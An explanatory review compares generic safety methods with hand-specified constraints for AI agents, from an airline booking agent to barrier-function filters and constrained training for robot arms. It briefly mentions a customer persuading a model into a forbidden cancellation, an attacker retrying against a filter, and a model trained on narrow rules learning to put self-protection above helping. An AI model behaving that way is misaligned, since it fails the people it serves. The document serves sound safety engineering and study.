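# Generic safety mechanisms and domain-specific constraints for deployed AI agents

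## The two approaches and how they are compared

An AI agent is a program or machine that takes actions as well as giving answers. It may cancel airline bookings, steer a car or move a robot arm, so its mistakes can send out a wrong refund or injure someone. Developers keep such agents safe in two broad ways. A generic mechanism is a safety method that they apply unchanged across tasks and that contains no hand-written knowledge of the particular domain, such as training a language model to refuse harmful requests. A domain-specific constraint is a limit on behaviour that people specify from knowledge of one domain, as a formula, a rule or a coded check. Many real systems contain both, so comparing the two usually starts with identifying which parts of a system are generic and which are domain-specific.

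An airline's customer-service agent might be a language model with tools for looking up, changing and cancelling bookings. The generic version has an instruction to "avoid harmful actions" and relies on the model's training for the rest. If a customer who flew on Monday asks on Tuesday to cancel the ticket and get a refund, the model has to guess what the airline wants, because the refund isn't clearly harmful and the instruction doesn't mention flown flights. In the domain-specific version, an engineer has changed the cancel function so that it looks up the booking and returns an error if the passenger has already flown any part of it. This check blocks the cancellation even if the customer persuades the model to attempt it.

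The example comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which takes the rule from τ²-Bench, a test in which a simulated customer talks to an airline agent. The test's designers put the rule in the agent's prompt but not in the cancel function, so an agent could still cancel a flown flight. Most of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed are vaguer than this. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 19 gave only broad goals with words like "unsafe" left undefined. Benchmarks show what researchers pay attention to, which may differ from what companies deploy.

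### Three questions that often run together

A rule in the prompt doesn't fit neatly into either approach. People wrote it using their knowledge of airlines, but it works only if the model follows it. It is therefore useful to consider separately who supplies the safety knowledge, where it is applied, and what protection it provides.

The knowledge can come from people, such as the airline's staff who know the rule about flown flights, or from data, such as the rated examples used to train a model to recognize harm. The same kind of safety component can come from either source. For example, engineers can derive a barrier function, which is a function of a system's state that is non-negative when the state is safe, by hand. This is hard and takes a lot of domain knowledge, so *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame,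 2024) surveys methods for learning barrier functions from data.

A safeguard can act in the agent's policy, the learned function that maps what the agent observes to what it does, or in a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action at run time and changes or blocks it if it would break a constraint. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) scores robots by the share of critical hazards that have a barrier, such as a mechanical limit or an independent filter, that works independently of the learned policy. A robot with ten critical hazards and barriers for seven of them scores 0.7, and its makers rely on the policy for the other three. The score does not measure how well each barrier works.

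Each method offers either a proof that holds under certain assumptions or a measured rate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes functions whose properties prove that a system can stay safe, given a model of how it moves and a set of constraints. The proof doesn't apply to a real machine that moves differently from the model. The coded airline check also assumes that the booking record is right and that no other tool can cancel the ticket. A guard model is a separate language model or classifier that labels inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. Its rate is measured in a test and carries over only if real use resembles that test.

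| Method | Who supplies the knowledge | Where it acts | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid harmful actions" | Data, through training | Policy | Measured rate |
| Flown-flight rule in the prompt | People | Policy | Measured rate |
| Flown-flight rule in the cancel function | People | Filter | Proof, if the record is right and no other tool cancels |
| Training with a cost limit | People define the cost, data shape the behaviour | Policy | Usually a measured rate |
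| Guard model trained on labelled examples | Data | Filter | Measured rate |
| Hand-derived barrier function | People | Filter | Proof, for a given model of the system |

"Generic" and "learned" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. In training with a cost limit, which is usually formulated as a constrained Markov decision process, the agent learns a policy π that maximises its expected total reward J(π) while keeping its expected total cost J_c(π) at or below a limit d. The training algorithm is generic, but somebody needs domain knowledge to decide what counts as a cost and how much of it to allow. The limit also applies to an average, so if each crash costs 1 and ends the trip, a limit of 0.1 per trip allows a crash on one trip in ten. A limit that must hold at every step is much stricter, and designers often leave it to an external filter, as Kushwaha, Ravish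 and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. A safety mechanism can also be generic without being learned. For example, a coded rule that asks the user to confirm every tool call would work on almost any agent.

Checks written in code can also depend on a learned model. Hong and colleagues list several guardrails in which a language model writes the checking code or decides how to apply it. Such a check may run as ordinary software, but it can still be the wrong check if the model made a mistake.

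### The parts the systems share

In a filtered system, the policy proposes an action and three components determine what is executed. Wang and colleagues call them the monitor, the fallback policy and the intervention scheme. In state x, with proposed action u, the monitor computes a value Δ(x, u). In the switching version, u goes ahead if the value is zero or more; otherwise the filter substitutes the fallback's action, π_s(x). A barrier-function filter instead solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to u, which gives smoother motion. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same three components to language-model agents. In the airline case, the monitor looks up the booking, and the fallback leaves the booking unchanged and returns an error.

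A state belongs to the safe set only if some sequence of actions keeps the system within its constraints from then on. Wang and colleagues use the example of a model car that must stay on a race track and below 1.5 metres per second, and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. If the car is half a metre from a wall and heading straight at it at top speed, it has not yet broken a constraint, but it is outside the safe set because it needs more than a metre to stop and cannot turn fast enough. Checking a call to the cancel function requires no such lookahead, because the violation happens when the function is called.

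Fallbacks deserve more attention than they get. Doing nothing is a safe fallback for an agent that manages bookings, but not for a drone, which falls if its motors stop. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) shows that a filter can use any fallback and keep its guarantee, provided the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will succeed. However, a weak fallback forces the filter to step in often. *Physical AI* (2026) adds practical conditions: up-to-date estimates of the state, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a backup for when the optimisation fails. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) let hand-written rules override a learned agent that plays Atari games. When the rules excluded every available action, their algorithm picked one at random from all of them, which is a tolerable fallback in a game.

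These parts are older than the agents. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the result behind barrier functions, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Roughly, a system never leaves a set if its motion at every point on the edge is inwards or along the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea through rediscoveries around 1970 and proof methods of the 2000s to the modern form, which limits how fast the function may fall towards zero anywhere in the safe set. Kushwaha and colleagues credit constrained decision processes to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced shielding for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They computed a filter in advance from a formal specification and a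 coarse model of the environment. The filter corrected only unsafe actions and worked with many kinds of learner, but people had to supply the specification and the model.

### Measuring errors

The miss rate is the share of unsafe actions that a filter lets through. The false-block rate is the share of safe actions that it stops. Task success is the share of tasks that the agent completes. A useless system can score very well on any one of these measures. For example, a cancel function has a miss rate of zero if it always returns an error and a false-block rate of zero if it never does.

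The two error rates also don't reflect how common unsafe actions are. Suppose 1,000 customers ask to cancel and 10 of them have already flown. A filter with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate stops 9 of those 10, but also about 50 customers who were entitled to cancel. False blocks also add up over long tasks. If an agent takes 20 safe actions in a row and each has an independent 5% chance of a false block, it finishes without interruption only 36% of the time. All of these rates should be measured on held-out data, meaning test cases not used to write the rules or train the model.

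*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) studies false blocks without a test sample by comparing the sets of states in which different filters leave the policy's action unchanged. If a filter keeps its safety guarantee, a larger set means it intervenes in fewer states. The practical benefit depends on which states the agent visits.

A less obvious problem with task success is that the answer key may be wrong. In the version of the airline test that UK Government BEIS documents, a task counts as a success only if the agent makes every tool call correctly and meets every goal. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of an earlier airline test that keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the discarded answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the written policy, the rules it is meant to apply, forbade it to cancel. An agent that followed the policy failed those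 tasks, so a coded check enforcing the policy would have appeared to lower performance.

Even with the answer key corrected, an agent's success rate does not measure its compliance. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports both for the same agents. One agent with 67.7% accuracy scored 0.92 on compliance, while another with 73.8% accuracy scored 0.88. On 26 tasks a gap of that size could be noise, but accuracy alone would not have shown it.

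### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is how well a safety method works under conditions it was not built or tuned for, such as a new task, environment, robot body or set of rules. A method can handle one of these changes and fail on another.

If the airline agent starts selling upgrades, it has a new task. The check on flown flights still protects cancellations, but nothing protects upgrades. Hong and colleagues prefer rules that hold across all of an agent's tasks to rules for a single task, such as asking permission before clicking a particular button, because someone has to write single-task rules again for every use. In a new environment, the task stays the same but the surroundings change, as when a warehouse robot moves to a kitchen or the airline replaces its booking database.

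Changing a robot's body mainly causes problems for safety proofs. The basic barrier methods need a model of the robot and its environment, as Guerrier and colleagues note, and a heavier arm brakes differently. The requirement to stay away from people still applies to the new arm, but engineers have to recalculate when it should start braking. Rule changes, however, are easier to make in code than in a trained model. If the airline decides to refund unused return legs, an engineer edits one condition in the cancel function. A company that trained the old rule into its model has to retrain the model or rely on an instruction in the prompt, which may not be enough.

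Nikonova and colleagues used the same override algorithm in five games but wrote the safety rules for each game by hand, so whether their approach transferred depends on whether one means the algorithm or the rules. Two road-crossing games could share the idea of avoiding cars, while the others needed rules about water, ghosts and bullets. The researchers describe writing rules by hand as cumbersome and slow, and they ran a short experiment in which the agent learned its rules instead.

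### The case for each approach

General methods can cover situations that nobody foresaw. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that rules often miss cases and do damage when followed rigidly, whereas good judgement can adapt. They also worry about side effects of training on narrow rules. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) likewise asks for good judgement where instructions don't address the situation. Both documents state a company's aims, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's models may fall short of them.

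The benchmark review partly supports this argument. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents included checkable rules for the agent as a whole. When an agent can open any website and run any command, it is nearly impossible to list everything it must not do. Even the airline has rules that are hard to code. For example, its agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and someone or something has to judge what counts as asking.

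Domain-specific constraints can rule an action out. Hong and colleagues argue that a company that would suffer badly from a single incident should not judge an agent by how it usually behaves, especially if someone is trying to manipulate it. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a filter with a 1% miss rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while the coded check on flown flights gives the same answer every time. Askell and colleagues partly agree, favouring firm rules where errors would have severe consequences or where flexibility would invite manipulation. They keep a short list of things the model should never do, but training alone cannot guarantee that the model will obey it. *Physical AI* describes a way to use both approaches, in which a general-purpose policy proposes actions and a separate mechanism confines it to a narrower range that engineers have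 validated.

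## A collision barrier around a general-purpose robot arm

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. One widely used example, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, can carry out requests such as "put the bowl on the stove" without anyone programming the motion. It learned from demonstrations, and nothing in it explicitly forbids contact with other objects, so it may knock over a wine bottle while completing the task. When researchers added an obstacle to simulated tabletop tasks, the arm disturbed it in more than four out of five episodes.

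A safety filter built on a barrier function can add the missing limit without changing the policy. This combines the two approaches. The policy is general, people supply the rule against touching an obstacle, and general-purpose vision models identify the object the rule applies to and locate it.

### How a barrier limits an action

Ames and colleagues describe a system whose state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. A smooth function h, with h(x) ≥ 0 exactly on the safe set, counts as a barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies

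dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger h is large, so the inequality lets it fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set h is zero and may not fall at all. Some earlier versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop an arm from ever moving closer to an obstacle.

The main theorem is that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if its controller always satisfies the inequality and the controller's actions don't jump as the state changes. If noise pushes the system out, h becomes negative, and the inequality then forces h to rise.

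At each step, the filter finds the permitted action closest to the policy's own by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h). Because dh/dt is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in about a millisecond.

Suppose an arm moves straight towards a box. Let h be the gap in metres and let α(h) = 10h. The gap shrinks at the arm's approach speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the inequality becomes v ≤ 10h. The arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when the gap is 5 centimetres, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre. If the policy outputs a steady 0.3 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the gap reaches 3 centimetres and then slows the arm. An arm that starts with a gap of h₀ and always moves at the limit has a gap of h₀e^(−10t) after t seconds, which never reaches zero. Sideways motion doesn't change the gap, so the filter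 doesn't restrict it.

Real controllers act in steps, so the factor of 10 is a design choice that depends on the step rate. At 20 steps a second, an arm moving at the limit covers half the remaining gap before the next correction. With α(h) = 30h, it could cover one and a half times the gap and hit the box.

A perception error can make the filter allow a collision. Suppose the cameras place the near surface of the box 2 centimetres too far away. The filter then computes a gap of h + 0.02 and allows a speed of 10(h + 0.02). When the arm touches the box, the computed gap is still 2 centimetres, so the filter still permits 0.2 metres per second. An arm that starts at a true gap of 5 centimetres and moves at the permitted speed makes contact after about an eighth of a second, and the computed inequality holds the whole time.

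One remedy is to subtract the largest possible error from the computed gap. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) develops a general version that builds a bound on the measurement error into the constraint. It also relates the worst-case error of a learned perception model to how densely its training data cover the possible states. A 2-centimetre allowance keeps the arm 2 centimetres away even when the estimate is perfect, which makes it harder to pick up an object next to the obstacle. The bound also has to be correct, and a small bound will be wrong if the vision system has picked out the wrong object.

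### AEGIS step by step

In *VLSA* (December 2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues presented AEGIS, a barrier filter that attaches to an existing vision-language-action model. They kept safety outside the policy partly because retraining the policy to be safe, as the SafeVLA system does, is resource-intensive and sets no explicit limit at run time.

AEGIS first gives a vision-language model the instruction and a picture of the scene, and the model identifies the one object most likely to get in the arm's way, such as a milk carton. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, then draws a box around the carton in the image. Software converts the depth readings inside the box from two cameras into points in space. It drops points outside a preset workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.

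The last step is the filter, which models the gripper as a second ellipsoid. It tracks a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid and sets h to the signed distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. While h is positive, the plane separates the two shapes, so they can't overlap. The optimisation adjusts the gripper's movement and rotation, with α(h) = 10h, and takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

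| Step | General part | Specified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Name the obstacle | Vision-language model | Prompt, list of preferred names, decision to guard one object |
| Locate it | Text-guided detector | Camera set-up |
| Fit an ellipsoid | Clustering and fitting methods | Workspace limits, the 20% cut |
| Correct the action | Barrier condition and optimisation | Gripper's size and offset, simplified model of the arm's motion, α |

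Nobody has to measure the milk carton or write a rule about it, which saves work compared with a conventional barrier. But some of the manual work is more specific than the table suggests. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) list the gripper dimensions they took from AEGIS for their comparison. One axis of the ellipsoid is 0.11 metres by default and 0.20 metres when the task involves orange juice, milk or alphabet soup. The longer ellipsoid accounts for the carton or can in the gripper, so a person has to know what the robot will pick up. A different gripper would also need new dimensions.

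### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built their own test, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles to LIBERO, an existing set of simulated manipulation tasks. SafeLIBERO has four suites of four tasks, which vary the layout, the object to move, the goal or the number of stages. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle close to the target object and one with it farther away but in the arm's path. That makes 32 scenarios, each with 50 randomised episodes, for a total of 1,600 episodes. According to the *SafeLIBERO Benchmark* page, an episode counts as a collision only if the designated obstacle moves more than a millimetre, so knocking over other objects doesn't count.

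AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% when the policy was free to move and rotate the gripper. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, even though the filter restricts the arm. Without the filter, the arm often knocked the obstacle into a position where it hid the target. Success rose most in the suite that varies the goal, from 60.0% to 82.8%.

On the long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, even though collision-free episodes rose from 16.5% to 59.8%. Hu and colleagues observe that a detour can leave the arm in states the policy rarely saw in training, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaves erratically and may not recover. They don't offer this as an explanation for the drop on long tasks, but a task with two pick-ups gives the arm more chances to reach an unfamiliar state.

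The gains in the abstract (59.16 points in obstacle avoidance and 17.25 in task success) match an easier setting, in which the policy can move the gripper but not rotate it. In that setting, AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes, and success on the long tasks rose from 35.8% to 43.8%. Hu and colleagues also ran the filter on a physical arm in two tasks. They report results consistent with the simulation but don't give collision rates.

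### Why a proven filter still collides

In the full setting, AEGIS still hit the obstacle in about 31% of episodes, despite a proof that the filter keeps the gripper clear. The proof applies to two ellipsoids that start out separated. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reuses the AEGIS barrier and lists the conditions the proof requires. The hazard must stay still, and the filter must have the arm's exact state and the exact shapes. A permitted action must always exist, and the arm must carry it out continuously and move as the model predicts. A camera-guided robot that receives 20 commands a second meets few of these conditions exactly.

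Hu and colleagues plot h over an episode and conclude that the filter works because h stays positive. The plot is good evidence that the optimisation works, but it can't show whether an obstacle is misplaced, because the filter computes h from the estimated ellipsoid, as in the example with the 2-centimetre error.

The paper attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may misplace it. Cleaning the depth points may also remove part of the obstacle, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The filter guards only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

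Three later groups reran AEGIS, and their results suggest that naming the wrong object explains little of the problem on this benchmark. Agarwal used a different vision-language model and measured collisions in 30.75% of episodes with static obstacles, almost the same as the original. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, gave the filter the obstacle's true label, and only 73.0% of episodes were free of collisions. Zhen and colleagues also supplied the true name and got 70.87%, which rose only to 72.94% when they used a newer vision model to locate the obstacle. The three groups define a collision differently, so a gap of two or three points means little, but all of these results fall far short of what the proof guarantees.

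The shapes included in the filter's model seem to matter more. Zhen and colleagues compared versions that guard different parts of the robot against different sets of obstacles. They counted an episode as safe only if no object irrelevant to the task moved more than a centimetre, and as a safe success if the robot also finished the task.

| What the filter guards | Obstacles modelled | Safe episodes | Safe success |
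|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 21.25% | 19.00% |
| Gripper, hand-set ellipsoid (AEGIS) | One | 70.87% | 51.06% |
| Gripper, hand-set ellipsoid | All | 82.75% | 46.25% |
| Gripper and held object | All | 68.40% | 46.96% |
| Whole arm | All | 77.50% | 46.31% |
| Whole arm and held object | All | 97.38% | 59.38% |

A barrier that covered the whole arm but not the object in its hand did worse than a crude ellipsoid around the gripper, probably because people had already stretched the ellipsoid to cover some of the things the robot carries. When the barrier covered both the arm and the held object, under 3% of episodes were unsafe. However, every version relied on the simulator to identify the objects the robot was supposed to touch, and a robot in a kitchen would have to identify them itself.

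The proof is also weaker than the result because it covers the time before and after a grasp but not the grasp itself. When the gripper closes on a carton, the protected shape suddenly grows to include the carton, which may already be too close to something else.

### Moving hazards and more of the arm

Agarwal's filter, published in September 2026, extends AEGIS in two ways. It guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids instead of one, each adding a constraint to the same optimisation. It also tracks a moving hazard. The system still names the object, detects it and fits an ellipsoid to it once at the start. It then uses optical flow, which measures how patches of the image shift, to move the centre of that ellipsoid every five control steps without changing its shape.

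The test had six conditions, in which the hazard stood still, circled, shuttled back and forth, or moved off by one of three distances. Each condition had 624 simulated episodes, and moving hazards travelled at 5 centimetres per second. On average across the conditions, the filter cut collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes and raised safe success from 29.35% to 50.43%. Overall task success changed little, from 62.93% without the filter to 61.38% with it.

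AEGIS, which never updates its estimate of the hazard, collided in 35.74% of the same episodes and had a safe success rate of 44.90%. The difference in collisions was statistically significant, but the difference in safe success was not. These rates count any disturbance of more than a millimetre as a collision. If only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, the collision rates were 53.85% with no filter, 23.61% with AEGIS and 13.17% with the five ellipsoids.

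Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm while a person carried the hazard across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. The sample is small, but the drop in contacts is consistent with the simulation.

Guarding more of the arm reduces collisions even when perception is perfect. Given the hazard's exact shape and motion, the gripper-only version collided in 21.94% of episodes and the five-ellipsoid version in 14.44%. Better cameras alone would not prevent all the collisions. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid, and the filter only approximates how each link will move when the gripper follows a command.

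On the static benchmark, the centre of the fitted ellipsoid was typically 20.8 millimetres from the true position, about the size of the error in the worked example. When Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid by 25 millimetres, the filter still achieved 92.0% of its original reduction in collisions. An enclosing ellipsoid bulges past the flat sides of a box, which may offset some of the error. Larger errors weakened the filter more, especially if the hazard had moved. With the hazard 50 millimetres from where the filter had last located it, only 27.6% of the reduction remained.

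The arm's speed limit has to account for a hazard's velocity as well as its tracked position. If a hazard approaches at 0.05 metres per second, the gap shrinks at the arm's speed plus 0.05, so the one-dimensional limit becomes v ≤ 10h − 0.05. Once the gap is under 5 millimetres, the arm has to back away. Agarwal's filter has no term for the hazard's velocity, so it would still allow a slow approach at that distance.

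Average rates can also hide a systematic mistake. In one condition, the collision rate was 22.44% with either the name the vision-language model generated or a corrected description. But in 6 of the 624 episodes, the same plausible but wrong phrase led the filter to guard a different object.

### When no safe action exists

When no action satisfies all the constraints, for instance because obstacles close in from two sides, Agarwal's filter runs the policy's original action and logs the event. This is a poor fallback because it removes the protection just when the filter has found no safe action. Partly for this reason, Agarwal treats the measured drop in collisions as an empirical result. Agarwal also suggests adding safe fallback behaviour.

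Zhen and colleagues let the optimisation break a constraint at a high penalty, so it always returns an action, usually one that breaks the limits only slightly. Their proof doesn't cover steps that break a constraint. A third option is an emergency stop, which *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses in its filter. Stopping suits an arm among stationary objects, but a moving object can still hit the stopped arm.

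A filter can also prevent a collision but keep the arm from finishing its task. On the static tasks, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but didn't finish rose from 1.50% without a filter to 21.94% with Agarwal's five ellipsoids. The policy doesn't receive the filter's corrections while it carries out a planned batch of movements, so it may keep directing the arm towards a route that the filter has blocked.

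### Choosing obstacles from the policy's attention

AEGIS needs a prompt and a list of likely obstacle names, and it guards only one object. KNOWS, a filter that Park and colleagues published in June 2026, instead identifies the policy's target object and treats every other movable object as an obstacle.

The information comes from inside the policy. Models like π0.5 contain many attention heads, small components that weight different parts of the image when computing an output. Park and colleagues ran four episodes, scored each head by how much weight it put on the object the arm needed at that moment, and chose the head with the highest score. During a task, the system adds up that head's weights within each object's outline over several recent frames, then divides by the object's area so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher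 than the others, the filter lets the gripper approach it. Otherwise, the filter treats every object as an obstacle. Reading the head takes under a millisecond, so the system can update the target at every step.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter modelled on AEGIS, which was given the obstacle's true outline at the start but never updated it. Averaged over the four suites, this fixed filter collided in about 71% of episodes with moving obstacles, little better than the unfiltered policy's 76%. KNOWS collided in about 27%. Its safe success rate was about 56%, compared with 26% for the fixed filter.

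With static obstacles, the fixed filter did somewhat better, colliding in about 21% of episodes against 27% for KNOWS. Park and colleagues call the two comparable, which is fair for most of the suites but overstates their similarity on the long tasks. When the obstacle stood in the arm's path on those tasks, KNOWS collided in 39.5% of episodes and the fixed filter in 14.0%. However, the fixed filter had the advantage of using the simulator's own data about the obstacle.

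KNOWS removes the obstacle prompt and the list of names, but it still needs manual work. People picked the attention head for this policy, tuned the thresholds by experiment, fine-tuned the object tracker on movable objects, and measured the gripper's ellipsoid. Like AEGIS, the filter protects only the gripper. It also uses a relaxed form of the separation condition, which Park and colleagues describe as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

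The filter now depends on the policy it is supposed to check. The attention head shows which object the policy is heading for, and that may not be the one the person asked for. If the policy reaches for the wrong glass, the filter may classify that glass as the target and let the gripper touch it. Park and colleagues found that attention to the correct object early in an episode was a good predictor of success on the long tasks. The signal is therefore useful as a warning, but it tends to be weaker in the episodes where the policy fails. A separate vision-language model also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to coincide with the policy's.

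### Guarding against everything in view

VLPSA, a filter by Wilkinson and colleagues, divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark which ones are occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics, over the free space, with h fixed at zero on every surface. The solution is smooth and positive throughout the free space, so the software can construct the barrier from the scene without anyone having to name the obstacles or fit a shape to each one. Unlike a barrier learned from data, this one always comes from the same equation, and only the map changes. The filter applies the constraint at hundreds of points on the arm and on anything it holds, and accounts for how obstacles move.

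On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same rules. But it completed fewer tasks (55.5% versus 68.1%), and the two had similar rates of safe success (52.1% for VLPSA and 54.4% for AEGIS). In the suite that varies the object to pick up, VLPSA completed 39.0% of tasks, while the unfiltered policy completed 49.5%. Wilkinson and colleagues saw failures in which the policy drifted off its path and then tried to grasp an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

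The guarantee holds if the sensors supply a cautious outer bound on every obstacle. It doesn't cover objects that no sensor sees, or a held object that slips a long way in the gripper. In tests on a physical robot, the arm twice placed a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, and h stayed positive throughout. The system had to clear the banana and the bowl from the map of occupied cells, because the filter would otherwise have kept the arm away from both. It took those two exceptions from the task description.

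## Safety trained into the robot's policy

The policy itself can also learn to avoid harmful contact. It then needs no obstacle map and no exceptions for objects the robot has to touch, but its safety depends on how well the learned behavior generalizes to scenes not seen in training.

### What task success leaves out

Most robot policies learn by copying demonstrations, and developers usually judge them by how often they finish the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 existing policies on standard simulated tasks and checked each run against up to eight kinds of safety limit. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot presses on something with more than 200 newtons of force, moves an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 millimetres, or tilts an object it is carrying by more than 15 degrees.

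Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, yet each broke a safety limit in 18% to 28% of its episodes. In a simulated kitchen, each policy broke a limit in 38% to 56% of its successful runs. More capable policies were no safer there. Across five policies that faced the same starting conditions, task success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

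The exact percentages depend on where people set the limits. Whichever policy controlled the robot, every successful run that moved an object from a drawer to the counter broke a limit, so that task may be impossible within the limits as written. Simulated contact forces are also unreliable. But Fan and colleagues found the same problem in a small trial on a physical arm, where 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

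### A price on violations

The usual algorithm for training with a cost limit d, also called constrained training, turns the limit into a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. It trains the policy to maximise expected reward minus λ times expected cost:

J(π) − λJ_c(π).

After each batch of episodes it adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

where C is the average cost in the batch and α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost drops below it.

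Suppose a shortcut past a table of glasses earns 1 extra point of reward but causes half a violation on average. When λ, the penalty per violation, is 1, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so the policy learns to take it. If the policy averages 12 violations against a limit of 2, and the step size α is 0.05, each update raises λ by 0.05 × (12 − 2) = 0.5. After three such updates, λ is 2.5 and the shortcut is worth 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 points, so the policy learns to go around the table.

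The update to λ depends only on the average cost per episode. If each collision counts as 1, a robot that bumps into two things in every episode has an average cost of 2. So does a robot that has no collisions in 95 out of 100 episodes and 40 in each of the other five. Both robots meet a limit of 2 and get the same λ, although the second occasionally does severe damage.

Training may also fail to keep the average cost within its limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports results for simulated cars trained this way with an average cost limit of 25 per episode. In the densest traffic, 39.2% of test episodes exceeded 25 and 31.6% exceeded 100. The episodes above 100 were enough on their own to put the average above 31.

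### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained training to a simulated household robot that finds an object, picks one up, or does both. They fine-tuned SPOC, a policy learned from demonstrations, for 15 million steps on each of the simpler tasks and 25 million on the combined one.

The costs come from five checks that people coded into the simulator. Each adds 1 when the robot

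- collides with something in a tight corner,
- hits an object that it saw recently but can no longer see,
- disturbs items in a crowded cluster,
- dislodges something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table, or
- touches anything on a list of dangerous equipment.

The software finds the precarious objects by giving every object in the room a tiny push, recording which ones move, and putting everything back. No real robot could do that, but the checks only have to run during training. The finished policy works from camera images and the instruction.

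The main comparison is with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting policy for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per episode, FLaRe | Cost per episode, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose slightly, but the robot still averages eight violations per episode on the combined task. Zhang and colleagues set each limit at 20% of the cost that FLaRe settled at, or roughly 8.7 for the combined task and 1.4 for picking up. The limits are therefore based on how badly an unconstrained policy behaves, not on how many broken glasses a household would accept.

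The training scenes also mattered a great deal. Training with the same algorithm in plain single rooms, without the planted hazards, raised the safety cost of finding an object from 1.85 to 5.01 and lowered the success rate to 64.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained policy under unfamiliar conditions. New colours for walls, floors and doors degraded performance the most. Safety cost rose from 1.85 to 3.10 for finding, from 0.37 to 1.82 for picking up, and from about 9 to 15.3 for the combined task, while success fell by no more than about six points. They describe the safety costs as highly stable, which is an overstatement because the cost for picking up nearly quintupled. All three costs were still well below FLaRe's in familiar colours.

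In unfamiliar types of building, such as shops and hospitals, SafeVLA averaged a cost of 1.0 against FLaRe's 10.5, but it completed only 39% of tasks. On tasks designed to be impossible, its cost was 2.2 and FLaRe's was 71.7. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously and then stop, whereas FLaRe kept colliding with things. Stopping is sensible when a robot can't work out how to proceed, but it means that some of SafeVLA's low cost in these tests comes from doing less.

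Another test used five types of hazard suggested by GPT-4, including falling objects and collisions with walls. SafeVLA's total cost on these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. However, the original five checks caught 95% to 100% of the violations in each new category, so the test shows little about hazards that those checks would miss.

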